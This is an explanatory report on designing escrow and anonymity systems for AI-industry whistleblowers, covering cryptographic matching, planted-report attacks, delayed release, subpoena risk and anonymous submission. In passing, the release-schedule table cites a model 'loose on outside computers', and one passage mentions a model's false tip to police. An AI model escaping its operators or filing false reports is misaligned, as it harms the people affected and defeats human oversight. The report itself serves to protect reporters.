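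Users must first prove who they are, for example with a passport. They then receive a fixed number of single-use tokens, one for each report they might file. The operators can check that a token is valid but can't tell whose it is unless a majority of them agree to trace it after a match. Arun and colleagues want people to register long before they have anything to report, because registering the day after an incident would point to that person as the reporter. Honest operators also file dummy reports at random times, so the arrival of a real one reveals little.

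Each reporter chooses a threshold, an option that Ayres and Unkovic considered and rejected. Arun and colleagues think that someone accusing an employer may want more than one other person to join the accusation. But a reporter could file a false report with a threshold of 99, confident that it would never be disclosed, and learn from a corrupt operator whether it matched anything. The software therefore compares only reports that are waiting for the same number of further matches. A false report is then as likely to be disclosed, with its author's name, as the real report it was meant to find.

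In tests with three to nine servers on several continents, registering took tens of seconds, and the system could process at most a few reports a minute. That would be fast enough for an AI escrow, which might receive a few reports a week.

The operators in this design can sometimes see that two reports match before either is due for release. The protocol of Kuykendall and colleagues hides this too. It stores the accused as solutions of an equation. Suppose two people have accused person 1, one has accused person 2, and the threshold is two:

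F(x) = (x − 1)² (x − 2)

F′(x) = (x − 1)(3x − 5)

The derivative F′ is zero at x = 1, because person 1 appears twice in F, but not at x = 2, because person 2 appears only once. The operators can run this test while all the numbers stay encrypted, so they learn only whether the newly accused person has reached the threshold. F′ is also zero at x = 5/3, which does not correspond to anyone on the list, so the protocol first multiplies F by a random polynomial to make such false results extremely unlikely.

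Kuykendall and colleagues expected their protocol to be fast enough for real use but did not build it or measure its speed. The work for each new report grows with the number already on file.

In *You Share Because We Care*, Koti, Kukkala and Patra later broke some of the protection in Arun and colleagues' system with attacks that exploit each report's threshold and the early matches, both of which the operators can see. The earlier system also didn't stop one person from filing the same report twice, which could release someone else's report too soon. Their replacement hides the thresholds and rejects duplicates. The full paper by Koti, Kukkala and colleagues (2023) confirms that users can also change or delete a report, which the earlier system did not generally allow.

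The repair made the system slower. Registering a user took about 12 seconds with three operators and 93 seconds with four, although the servers could do all but 2 seconds of that work in advance. Matching also takes longer as reports accumulate.

| Design | Who could open a report without a match | Threshold | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callisto, 2018 | A lawyer with a user account and a copy of the database | Two | None published |
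| Arun and colleagues | A majority of the operators | Chosen by each reporter, visible to operators | Tens of seconds to register; a few reports a minute |
| Kuykendall and colleagues | A set number of operators acting together | The same for everyone | None |
| Koti and colleagues | At least two operators acting together | Chosen by each reporter and hidden | 12 to 93 seconds to register |

Rajan and colleagues knew of an early version of the design by Arun and colleagues but preferred their own, Callisto, in which users trust one non-profit that owes nothing to anyone they might report. Rajan and colleagues argue that people trust those they can hold to account, and that it is hard to say who is accountable when a collective fails. Collectives are also awkward to set up, because whoever persuades the members to take part may gain influence over them. Rajan and colleagues also object to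 registering users with an outside authority, which would then have a list of people likely to make a report.

Rajan and colleagues give no evidence about which arrangement survivors prefer. An AI engineer might reasonably worry about a single custodian funded by one group of donors and subject to one country's courts. But a collective needs at least three organisations that engineers have heard of and that will run servers for years. Few bodies specialise in AI whistleblowing, so a new AI escrow would probably have to start with one custodian and outside lawyers. It could still ask a university or a foreign charity to hold half of the server key.

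### What to match when a hazard has no phone number

An escrow for AI insiders already exists, but it relies more on people than on cryptography. Psst, a non-profit that helps tech and government workers raise concerns together, launched an online "safe" in January 2025. According to TIME, depositors can speak to a lawyer at once or ask Psst to do nothing unless someone else comes forward with similar concerns. AIWI describes the safe as end-to-end encrypted, but Psst asks depositors a few questions to help its legal team decide whether to decrypt a deposit and contact them. Its lawyers can therefore apparently read deposits that have no match. Psst's employees still matched deposits themselves in August 2025, according to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025).

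An employee who reads two reports can see that they describe the same hazard in different words. Encrypted matching usually can't, because changing one character of the input produces an unrelated tag. Reporters therefore have to enter exactly the same match key, the piece of information that the software compares. A badly supervised test has no identifier like a phone number that reporters could use as the key.

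A Harvard group has built a prototype for Psst that uses a very simple matching key. Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* says two reports match if they have the same company name and issue type, such as "fraud" or "AI safety". According to Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows*, independent servers hold fragments of each report and release them once enough matching reports arrive. The fragments combine into a text that only the chosen recipient can decrypt, so even someone who broke into all the servers could not read it.

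"AI safety" is a broad category at a company that builds AI. Suppose that three employees of the San Francisco company each deposit a report:

- The infrastructure engineer reports that nobody watches the logs during the overnight tests. The engineer uses the model's internal codename, and picks "monitoring" as the failed safeguard and "unsafe practice" as the event category.
- A tester reports the same tests but worries more about the working passwords. The tester uses the model's public name, and picks "access controls" and "near miss".
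- A product manager reports that the company launched the same model before finishing its safety tests. The manager uses the public name, and picks "pre-launch testing" and "unsafe practice".

The engineer's and tester's reports should match, and the manager's should stay sealed. The table shows what different keys would do.

| Match key | Engineer and tester | Manager's report |
|---|---|---|
| Company and "AI safety" | Match | Wrongly matches both |
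| Company and model | Missed | Wrongly matches the tester's |
| Company and event category | Missed | Wrongly matches the engineer's |
| Company and one failed safeguard | Missed | Stays sealed |
| Company and every failed safeguard | Match, if the tester also ticks "monitoring" | Stays sealed |
| Company, model, safeguard and date | Missed | Stays sealed |

A narrow key can make a match much less likely. In the earlier example of six people and a threshold of two, the chance of a match was 58%. If each depositor is equally likely to choose either of two labels for the hazard, the chance that two reports share a label falls to 42%, and with three labels it falls to 32%.

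A broad key can instead match reports that concern different things, and the harm depends on what happens after a match. If the software sends matched reports straight to a regulator, the engineer may end up reporting alone, which the escrow was meant to prevent. If it sends them to a lawyer, the lawyer can see that the reports are unrelated and keep both confidential. The reporters then lose some privacy and the lawyer loses an hour. An AI escrow with legal review can therefore use a fairly broad key. The best choice is probably the company plus a short public list of safeguards, from which reporters tick all that apply. As in Callisto's system, a match on any one would be enough.

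Software that compares the meaning of free text might avoid the need for a list, but Arun and colleagues point out that loose matching makes thresholds ambiguous. The engineer's report might resemble the tester's, and the tester's might resemble the manager's, while the engineer's and manager's have little in common. It is then unclear whether the three reports meet a threshold of three.

Sometimes reporters can use a fixed text as the key. *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* (2021) proposes a system that keeps the messaging service from seeing complaints about a message until enough people have complained about it. Former OpenAI employees could similarly have matched their reports on the standard wording of the non-disparagement clause. Staff who know of a bad test could use its internal run number if they all have access to it.

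*SeCritMass* (Breuer, 2024) avoids the problem by publishing the text. Someone anonymously posts a petition, perhaps demanding that the company monitor every overnight test, and colleagues add encrypted signatures. Each signature releases one piece of the key, and when enough people have signed, anyone can read all the names. If the petition expires first, the organisations holding the remaining pieces delete them. Everyone who signs is complaining about the same thing, but the employer can read the petition from the first day and start looking for its author.

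Short lists also weaken security. Six companies and thirty safeguards make only 180 possible keys. Limiting requests to the key server can stop someone from trying billions of phone numbers, but a person with a user account could try 180 phrases over a few weeks. With a copy of the database, they could then list every company and safeguard with a report waiting. The protocol of Kuykendall and colleagues, which hides these counts even from its operators, would therefore be more useful for AI hazards than for harassment.

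Encryption also prevents the custodian from noticing that a report is urgent. The software would therefore have to ask about any immediate danger before encrypting the report, and offer to put the reporter in touch with a lawyer.

### Planted reports

Kuykendall and colleagues imagine a man called Bob who wants to know whether anyone has accused him. A match requires three accusations, so he accuses himself twice under false names. If someone else has already accused him, his two complete the match and a lawyer contacts his false identities, so he learns of the accusation.

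An AI company could plant reports in the same way to find out which of its staff had complained. With a threshold of two, it would need only one false report for each safeguard on the list. If the key were just the company and "AI safety", a single false report would match any safety complaint about the company. If the system introduces matched reporters to each other, the company might learn the name of the person who complained.

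The escrow can start by accepting reports only from verified insiders, which keeps out strangers and invented people. Arun and colleagues suggest that an employer could certify its own staff, but an employer facing complaints could certify people who don't exist, so the custodian needs another way to check where a reporter works. Even then, a member of the company's security team would pass the check, because they do work there.

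Tracing reports after a match may deter some of these people. In the designs by Arun and colleagues and by Kuykendall and colleagues, a false report can be traced to a real person once it has matched. Arun and colleagues assume that an attacker fears the law or public opinion, and suggest making it a crime to plant reports. Without such a law, tracing might not deter a security team that sees finding leakers as its job. Tracing would also work less well if users could delete their reports, so the limits on withdrawal that Ayres and Unkovic favoured would help here too. Alternatively, the custodian could let users withdraw a report from matching but keep a sealed record of who filed it.

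People can also look for signs that a report is false. Trapp expects lawyers or journalists to filter out spurious reports to Psst once they read them. This will catch careless fakes, but a company that plants a report about its own tests may know more about them than the engineer does, so accurate detail proves little. Asking each reporter to sign a statement that the lawyer is allowed to send to a regulator would be a better test. An honest reporter who wanted others to come forward too might agree, while someone planting a report for the employer would be creating evidence against it.

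The most useful protection is for a separate lawyer to contact each reporter, as Callisto does, and to disclose nothing about the other person. Psst connects two people only if both consent, but consent alone isn't enough, because someone who planted a report will always consent. The lawyers should not confirm that a match exists until they are satisfied that both reports are genuine. In a team of six, even knowing that a match exists could lead someone to search for the other reporter. The lawyers could also contact some unmatched depositors at random, so that a call from a lawyer wouldn't reveal a match, but this would take up their time and might raise false hopes.

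An employer could also attack the escrow without planting a report. Breuer warns of a "honeypot", a petition whose author secretly keeps the key and can read every signature. The defence is to generate the key in a way outsiders can check and have a well-known organisation run the system.

Breuer also considers coercion. The petition accepts only one signature from each person, so a manager could find out who has already signed by making employees sign under supervision and seeing whose signatures the system rejects as duplicates. Adding new signatures to the public list after a random delay gives partial protection, because the manager can't immediately see whether the system accepted one. The manager also takes a risk, since each new signature brings the petition closer to its threshold.

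## Setting a date or event for delayed release

A custodian can release a report on a date or after an event that the reporter chooses, instead of waiting for a match. The engineer in San Francisco could deposit an account of the unwatched overnight tests now and have the custodian release it in six months, whether or not a colleague comes forward. But the engineer will still be alone when it comes out, and nobody will have been warned in the meantime.

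### What a delay gains and what it costs

The simplest benefit of delayed release is a dated record. If the engineer writes down tonight who approved the tests and what the manager said, the company can't easily claim a year later that the engineer made it up after a bad performance review.

Delay also gives the engineer time to find another job and leave before the company can fire them, though it can still sue or refuse a reference. Leaving first may also reduce the engineer's legal protection. New York's labour law protects former employees, but extending California's SB 53 to them has only been proposed.

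A gap between the event and the report makes it harder to guess who reported it. If a regulator calls the day after an argument about the launch date, the manager only has to remember who objected. Six months later, people have joined and left the team, and more people may have seen the logs.

Delaying release can also give the company time to fix the fault before the public hears of it, but only if someone tells the company. Otherwise, the company has no new reason to change anything.

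Suppose, as an invented figure, that each unwatched night carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious damage. The chance of damage over n nights is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 0.7% for a week, 8.6% for 90 days and 31% for a year. The company may also delete the logs that would have proved the report during the delay. Outsiders also criticise lateness itself. According to Hoefer, police in Philadelphia criticised Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report its model's false tip.

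A custodian can avoid much of this cost by telling one audience at once and making another wait. The best-established deadlines work this way.

### Four clocks already in use

| Model | Who learns at once | Length of the delay | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act complaint | The government | At least 60 days | A judge, at the government's request |
| SEC reward rules | The company or another authority | 120 days | Nobody, though some people may skip the wait in an emergency |
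| Software flaw found by Google's Project Zero | The software's maker | 90 days, plus 30 if the maker fixes it in time | Google, which sets the policy |
| Private dated record | Nobody, or only a lawyer | As long as the reporter likes | The reporter |

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue, on the US government's behalf, a company that has cheated the government of money. Under *Title 31* of the United States Code, the person files the complaint in secret and gives the government a copy with substantially all the evidence. The court keeps the complaint sealed for at least 60 days, and the company doesn't receive it until the court orders it. Meanwhile, the government investigates and decides whether to take over the case.

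Sabis (2020) explains in *Federal Magistrate Judge Grants Government Late Intervention in Health Care Fraud Case* that the government can ask for more time if it shows good cause, and it usually does. Holland & Knight (2023) describes a dispute over repeated extensions in a case that James Aldridge, who worked at Corporate Management, filed in May 2007.

A person who files under the False Claims Act has little say over when the secrecy ends. In *United States of America et al v. King Pharmaceuticals, Inc. et al* (2011), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused requests from both sides to keep any part of the record sealed. In return for this exposure, the Act offers a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%, and gives workers who suffer retaliation their jobs back with double the lost pay. It also penalises waiting, because once one person has sued,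 only the government can bring a related case on the same facts. The Act might help an insider whose company lied about safety tests to win a federal contract, but it wouldn't help an engineer whose employer has cheated nobody.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays rewards for information that leads to successful enforcement. The eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions* gives someone who first reports inside their company 120 days to send the SEC the same information and keep the date of their internal report. This protects their claim if a colleague goes to the SEC in the meantime. The SEC lengthened the period from 90 days, according to Cooley's *Final Whistleblower Rules*. In a 2025 order, the SEC found that a claimant had failed to meet the rule because more than 120 days had passed since a journalist gave the information to another agency.

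Directors, officers and compliance staff who learn of misconduct through their work generally can't earn a reward until 120 days after they report it to the company's senior legal or compliance staff, or to their own supervisor. They can skip the wait if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation, or that disclosure is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.

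These rules determine who gets paid and don't stop anyone from reporting sooner. But under the *Digital Realty* ruling, an employee has no Dodd-Frank protection against retaliation while waiting for the company to act.

In software security, the delay puts pressure on the company to fix the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, tells the maker about a flaw and publishes the technical details after 90 days. Willis (2025) explains that if the maker fixes the flaw in time, users get another 30 days to install the repair. Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy* cites Google's figure that makers fixed 97.7% of reported flaws within the deadline. This shows that 90 days is usually enough, but not what makers would have done without a deadline. A similar *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* from another project allows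 only seven days, plus three days' grace, when attackers are already using the flaw.

Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week, naming the maker, the product, the filing date and the deadline but giving no technical details. An AI custodian could do the same, and the company would know that the public was watching the deadline, but its security team would also know to start looking for the source. Google's researchers can accept that because they don't work for the company they are reporting. When the reporter belongs to a team of six engineers, the custodian should tell the company privately and leave out the filing date.

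A record prevents no harm while it stays private. Ayres and Unkovic describe a stricter arrangement at a Denver addiction clinic, where patients could leave a self-incriminating letter for the clinic to mail if a test found cocaine. An AI company could bind itself in the same way by depositing its own account of a fault with a custodian, who would send it to the regulator if the company missed the repair deadline.

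### The Belfast Project

Boston College promised a much longer delay, agreeing to keep recordings of interviews secret until each speaker died. It began sponsoring the interviews in 2001 with people who had taken part in the Troubles, the armed conflict in Northern Ireland. They included members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and the loyalist Ulster Volunteer Force. Some described serious crimes, and the IRA had a code of silence that its members might enforce.

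Its staff knew the law might not allow this. In May 2000 the librarian, Robert O'Neill, warned Ed Moloney, the journalist who had proposed the project, that the library couldn't guarantee confidentiality against a court order, according to the district court ruling *In re Request from the United Kingdom* (Young, 2011). Moloney's contract therefore required a guarantee of confidentiality to each interviewee "to the extent that American law allows".

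The form interviewees signed omitted those words. It restricted access until after the interviewee's death and said that "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me". O'Hara (2019), the judge in *R v Ivor Bell*, concluded from the available evidence that none of the interviewees knew American law could override the form.

The college took physical security seriously. Transcripts used codes instead of names, and only O'Neill and Moloney had access to the key. The project's leaders decided the recordings would be safe only in the United States, and the library kept them in a room that few people could enter.

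In 2010 Moloney published a book based on interviews with two men who had died. News reports also revealed that Dolours Price, who was still alive, had given interviews and admitted involvement in IRA murders. One victim was Jean McConville, a mother killed in 1972 whose body stayed hidden for 30 years. British authorities asked for the recordings under a treaty with the United States.

The first subpoenas, in May 2011, named Price and Brendan Hughes. The promise to Hughes had expired when he died, and the college handed over his interviews right away, according to the First Circuit's *Errata Sheet*. In August a broader subpoena demanded every interview with information about McConville's abduction or death. The college challenged it, and Young reviewed more than 170 interviews with 24 people and ordered the college to surrender 85.

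The college appealed. Torruella (2013), writing for the appeals court in *In re Request from the United Kingdom*, repeated the court's earlier view that breaking a promise of confidentiality was not in itself a legal injury that could stop a criminal subpoena. Price had died that January, but the case continued because the investigation covered other people too. But the court found most of the 85 interviews irrelevant and cut the number to 11. A man coded as "Z" had given 42 interviews, and only two contained anything relevant.

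Those two led to Z's prosecution. On the recordings, Z mentioned a divorce, a brother called Billy and time in prison with the republican leader Gerry Adams, and he repeatedly called himself Ivor. Prosecutors charged Ivor Bell with soliciting McConville's murder. O'Hara excluded the recordings in October 2019 because the false guarantee might have left Bell free "to lie, to distort, to exaggerate", and because the interviewer was clearly biased against Adams. The jury acquitted Bell the next day, after the prosecution offered no further evidence, according to the Public Prosecution Service's *PPS statement regarding the acquittal of Ivor Bell*.

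The police wanted other recordings too. Winston Rea, a loyalist, lost his legal challenge (Coghlin, 2015, *Rea's (Winston Churchill) Application*), later faced murder charges and died before the trial ended. Anthony McIntyre, who had interviewed Bell, had also recorded an interview about his own past. He mentioned it on the BBC in May 2014, and the police soon asked for it (Judicial Communications Office, *Summary of judgment In re Anthony McIntyre*). In April 2024, a court lifted a ban on police access to those recordings (Erwin, 2024, *Boston College tapes*).

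A custodian shouldn't promise more secrecy than the law lets it keep. Boston College could have promised to resist a court order while admitting that it might lose. Fewer people would have talked, and McIntyre swore that he would not have taken part had he understood the legal risk. But the college should have let everyone make that choice with the risk explained.

Storing the recordings abroad didn't protect them, because the two governments had a treaty. Publishing the first two accounts endangered the rest by showing the police what the archive held. The appeals court's close reading also suggests the simple precaution of keeping each incident in a separate file, so that a demand for one doesn't bring in the others.

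AI reports may be easier to defend against subpoenas than the Belfast material was, because the Belfast subpoenas served a murder investigation. Young describes a civil case in which Microsoft demanded two researchers' interviews with employees of its competitor Netscape. The appeals court refused the demand, partly because Microsoft could get the information in other ways. A custodian can't count on the same result, because judges weigh each case separately. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says that state laws protecting journalists' sources generally don't cover academic researchers and don't apply in federal court. Legal privilege may protect a custodian's reports more reliably.

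### How a small yearly risk grows

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a court forces a custodian to disclose a report. The chance that the report stays secret for ten years is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 1 − 0.817 = 18.3%

A risk that looks negligible in any one year grows to about 18% over ten years and 45% over 30 years. Thirty years is a plausible wait for an archive that opens when people die. Over 120 days, the risk is only 0.7%.

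The 2% figure is an assumption, and the risk is unlikely to stay constant. In Belfast, it jumped once the book came out. A custodian can do little to prevent such a jump, but it can keep delays short and destroy names it no longer needs.

### Locks that rely less on one custodian

Cryptography can help with dates as well as matching. The simplest tool is a hash, a formula that turns any file into a short string of characters (64 for the common SHA-256). Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly create a second file that produces the same string.

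The engineer could save an account of the tests, calculate its hash and publish only the hash. Anyone who later receives the account can repeat the calculation and confirm that the same file existed on the day the hash appeared. The forum user tptacek, commenting on *Policy and Disclosure*, describes security researchers doing this to show that they had already found a flaw.

A hash proves that the file existed by a certain date, but not who wrote it or whether the account is true. Someone could publish hashes of ten contradictory accounts and later reveal only the one that turned out right. If the account is short, an employer could guess its wording and test each guess against the hash, so the engineer should add a long random number to the file. The engineer doesn't need a trustee and can decide never to reveal the file, but the hash is useless if the file is lost.

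To make sure someone can eventually read the report, the engineer can encrypt it and split the key among trustees. As in Callisto's matching system, the split can use points on a line. Three trustees each hold one point, and any two together can open the report on the agreed date.

The choice of how many must cooperate involves a trade-off. Suppose that each trustee has a 2% yearly chance of having to surrender its piece to a court and a separate 2% chance of closing down or losing it, and that the trustees' fortunes are independent. Over ten years the results are:

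| Pieces needed | Courts could open the report early | Too few pieces survive to open it |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 45% | 0.6% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 9% | 9% |
| All 3 | 0.6% | 45% |

Requiring two of the three trustees' pieces to rebuild the key is a reasonable compromise. The trustees should be in different countries, although the Belfast case shows that one country can use a treaty to obtain material held in another. The engineer should also publish a hash of the report, which would show that it existed by that date, though not that it is true. To cancel the release, the engineer has to persuade two trustees to delete their pieces and trust that they kept no copies.

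Time-lock encryption is meant to delay release without relying on trustees. In one version, the sender multiplies two secret prime numbers, then makes the key by repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product. For example, the primes 7 and 11 have the product 77. Starting from 2, the first three squarings give 4, 16 and 25 (the remainder of 256), and the tenth gives 16.

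Someone who knows only the 77 has to do all ten squarings in order, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. The sender knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With much larger primes and trillions of squarings, the sender needs only moments to lock a report that takes others years to open.

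Nobody can predict well how long a time-lock puzzle will keep a report sealed. In 1999 Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, published a puzzle meant to take 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

Another version releases the report on a set date. A group of organisations publishes a new key at regular intervals, and the sender locks the report so that only the key due on the chosen date will open it. If enough of the organisations conspire, they can open it early, and if the group shuts down before that date, the report may stay locked forever.

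Neither version proves when the sender wrote the report or whether it is true. Once other people hold copies, the reporter can't cancel the release. With the key-publishing version, the reporter also can't release the report early unless they kept a readable copy. Time locks therefore suit historical records better than reports of ongoing hazards. If the overnight tests became more dangerous, a custodian holding a time-locked report could do nothing with it.

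### A release schedule for AI reports

The schedule below bases each delay on how dangerous it is to wait. It draws on the rules above and California's 24-hour limit for imminent danger, but nobody has tested these periods on AI incident reports.

| Urgency | Example | When someone who can act learns of it | When the custodian may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could be hurt within days | A model is loose on outside computers | Within hours, and never later than 24 | Once publication won't add to the danger |
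| The danger continues | Unwatched overnight tests | Within seven days | After 90 days, or 30 days after a repair if that is later |
| The event is over but could recur | A launch before the safety tests were finished | Within 90 days | After 120 days |
| Nobody is in physical danger | A contract that forbids criticism | On a date or event the reporter chooses, within a year | At the same time, if the reporter agrees |

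The reporter can shorten any of these periods. Only reporters in the last group can extend theirs, one year at a time, because each extra year adds to the risk of exposure. If the custodian loses touch with a reporter in that group, it should destroy the report when the year runs out, unless the reporter has asked for release.

An engineer might choose a long delay for a report that turns out to be urgent, or the danger might grow after the deposit. The custodian therefore needs an emergency exception that allows early release. It should apply only when waiting would probably lead to death, serious injury or comparable damage, and the recipient could realistically prevent that harm.

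The custodian's duty officer and an outside specialist with no ties to the company should both have to agree to any early release. They should try to reach the reporter first, but for no more than a few hours. If the specialist can't be reached either, the duty officer should decide alone. The release should describe the hazard but omit the reporter's name and any detail the recipient doesn't need. An independent reviewer should examine every such decision afterwards.

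For this to work, the custodian has to read each report when it arrives. Before anyone deposits one, it should explain in plain language:

- who will read the report, and who can release it early without the reporter's consent;
- that a court may order disclosure, and whether the custodian will resist and warn the reporter;
- what happens if the reporter dies or the custodian closes;
- which legal deadlines may pass while the report waits, including the SEC's 120 days;
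- that leaving out a name may not hide the author of a report from a small team.

Reporters may object that a promise with an emergency exception is hardly a promise. The exception also applies to the most serious reports, and the people who file those may have the most to fear. Some will stay silent, and many more could do so if a custodian even once uses the exception for something that isn't an emergency. NASA's aviation system passes on reports of crimes and accidents with names attached and still receives more than 10,000 reports a month. That is only partly reassuring, because investigators would usually find out about a plane crash anyway, whereas an AI insider may be the only source.

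Suppose that ten engineers would each report a different live hazard if the custodian promised absolutely to delay release, but only four would if the promise had an exception for emergencies. The exception would still be better for live hazards, because the custodian could use four warnings in time instead of none. For less urgent reports, the exception has no benefit, so every engineer it deters is a loss. This is a strong reason to define emergencies narrowly and to withhold the reporter's name even in an emergency.

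An engineer who still can't accept the exception can keep a private record and publish its hash. The custodian should make clear that this protects the engineer's evidence but doesn't warn anyone.

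## Hiding the reporter's identity from submission to publication

Suppose the engineer in San Francisco decides to report the unwatched overnight tests without giving a name. The company's network could record the upload, and a colleague could overhear a follow-up call. An investigator might show the report to the manager it criticises. The published version might include a fact that only four people knew. Encrypting a report while it waits for a match solves none of these problems, so the custodian has to plan for each stage separately.

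### Sending the report

A website normally receives each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. If the engineer files the report from the office, the employer can see which site they visited, but usually not what they typed.

A hack in 2026 showed how much data a careless custodian can keep. P3 Global Intel, a Texas company, runs anonymous tip lines for thousands of clients, including police forces, schools and the US military. In March a hacker announced a break-in that yielded more than 8 million tips and 93 gigabytes of data, according to *Hacker says they compromised millions of confidential police tips* (Satter, 2026). Straight Arrow News' *Millions of ‘anonymous’ crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack* reports 8.3 million records, the oldest from 1987. The records included chats with tipsters and the ID numbers and passwords tipsters used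 to check on their reports, all in readable form.

The hackers also exposed an internal page about an optional feature that records tipsters' IP addresses for up to 90 days. Clients can request the addresses after serious misuse, such as a threat to someone's life. Straight Arrow News points out that a police officer accused of misconduct might use the feature to find the accuser.

*Massive Data Breach Exposes Over 8 Million Police Tips in US* gives the only available explanation of the cause, but its publisher, ThreatCluster, is a news aggregator and a weak source. According to the article, the hacker tricked their way into a client's account, then used a software flaw to reach everything else. P3's parent company said it had hired forensic investigators and had not confirmed that anyone had accessed sensitive information.

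Whatever the cause, P3 could have limited the damage by storing less data. A tip line doesn't need readable copies of decades-old tips, and if it never records IP addresses, it can't leak them.

Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. Free software for such a platform already exists. SecureDrop, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains for news organisations, works like this:

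1. The reporter opens the site in Tor Browser, which relays the connection through several volunteers' computers so that the site never learns the reporter's IP address.
2. The site gives the reporter a random passphrase, so they need no email address or account name.
3. The server encrypts the report with the organisation's public key. Staff carry the encrypted file to a computer that never connects to the internet, which holds the private key.
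4. The reporter returns with the passphrase to read any reply.

Someone who hacks the server therefore can't open the reports stored there. But a custodian that promises to act on urgent warnings within 24 hours needs staff to carry files to the isolated computer every day.

GlobaLeaks is easier to run. The custodian can write its own questionnaire, send each type of report to a particular member of staff and set a date for automatic deletion. The reporter gets a receipt number to use when they return to the site. Staff read reports in an ordinary browser, so a hacker who controls a staff member's computer may be able to read them too. GlobaLeaks can also accept reports from people who aren't using Tor, which is convenient but lets an employer see the visit if the reporter is on its network.

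Tor hides which site a person visits, but not that they are using Tor. In 2013 a Harvard student sent a hoax bomb threat through Tor to avoid an exam. Investigators found him because the university's records showed he had used Tor on its wifi just beforehand. An engineer who opens Tor Browser on the company network could stand out in the same way.

The Guardian, a British newspaper, released a different design in 2025, built with computer scientists at the University of Cambridge. Every copy of its news app regularly sends a small encrypted dummy message. When a reader writes to a journalist, the real message replaces a dummy, so someone watching the network sees the same traffic from every phone. The app also keeps a locked file of constant size on each phone, so someone who searches the phone can't tell whether its owner has written to a journalist.

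This works because many people have the app for other reasons. A report's anonymity set is the group of people who could plausibly have written it. If an app were used only for reporting AI hazards, that group would be small and its members would already look suspicious. An AI custodian would therefore do better to join an existing app than to launch its own. The method suits a short first message better than a folder of logs.

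### Proving employment without a name

A custodian also wants to know that an anonymous reporter works at the company. A photograph of a staff badge proves this but reveals the reporter's name. A blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s, keeps the name hidden by letting someone sign a token without seeing it.

Suppose a professional association checks the engineer's payslip and then issues a token. Real tokens are hundreds of digits long, but the method also works with arithmetic that wraps round at 33, like a clock. The association publishes one number, 3, for checking signatures and keeps another, 7, secret for making them.

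1. The engineer's computer picks a token, 5, and a random number, 2. It sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which wraps round to 7.
2. The association raises what it received to its secret power. 7⁷ wraps round to 28, which it sends back.
3. The computer divides by the random number to get 14, which is the association's signature on the token 5.

The engineer attaches 5 and 14 to the report. The custodian calculates 14³ = 2,744, which wraps round to 5, so the signature is genuine. The association saw only 7 and 28, and it can't link either number to the report, because a different random number would have produced the same 7 from a different token.

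The association still knows who asked for a token. If only four people at the company have one, the reporter is hidden among at most four people, so the association should issue tokens routinely to all its members at AI companies.

The engineer can also use a work email as evidence of employment. Company mail servers add a digital signature to outgoing messages so that recipients can detect forgeries. With a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, the engineer can prove that they hold a message from the company's server to someone on its staff. Nobody has to inspect a payslip, but copying the message out of a work account may leave a trace. Former staff could also pass the test with an old email, so the proof should include a recent date. The custodian should never check employment by sending a code to a work address, because the employer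 can search its mail for the code.

### Asking more questions

Anonymous reports often lack information investigators need. The P3 records include a 2020 tip from a woman enlisting in the US Army, who said that a recruiter had sexually assaulted her. She asked to stay anonymous, and an official replied that the allegations would be "nearly impossible" to investigate without more identifying information. The hack exposed this exchange to strangers.

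A custodian can make that choice less stark by asking in its first reply who else knows the facts, whether the reporter has already complained about them, and which details would point to one person. The custodian and reporter can then agree on what the custodian may raise with the company. The custodian should leave its replies in the encrypted mailbox until the reporter collects them from a personal device. If it learns the reporter's name, it should store the name apart from the case file and limit who can access it, as Occupational Health & Safety's *AI in the Public Sector* advises.

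Each answer also makes the reporter easier to find. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Reddit users who discussed films. The researchers split each person's posts into two profiles and asked language models to match them. With the system set so that 90% of the matches it proposed were right, the models found 3.1% of the matches when the two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% when they had ten or more. A custodian should therefore ask only questions whose answers could change what it does next.

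### How Barclays' chief executive searched for a letter writer

The best-documented danger during an investigation is that the person accused gets hold of the report. This happened in 2016 at Barclays, a British bank. The *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, describes what happened.

On 21 June a member of the Barclays board received a letter signed "John Q. Public" from someone who claimed to be a shareholder. The writer criticised the hiring of a senior employee and questioned how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with concerns about that employee at a previous firm. Staley had a copy within two days and emailed it to a friend outside the bank. A second letter arrived on 24 June, apparently from a group of Barclays staff.

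The bank's whistleblowing policy covered only employees. Staley accepted that it might protect the people who wrote the second letter, but thought the first came from an outsider with a grudge. On 28 June he told the bank's security department to find out who had written the first letter. The next day senior colleagues advised him to stop, and he did.

On 8 July the compliance department told Staley that the allegations about recruitment seemed unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. Without checking, he told the security department that he had clearance to resume the search. By 27 July contacts in the United States had supplied the date, time and place of the postage purchase, and the price. The security department tried and failed to get video of the purchase, and it never identified the letter's author.

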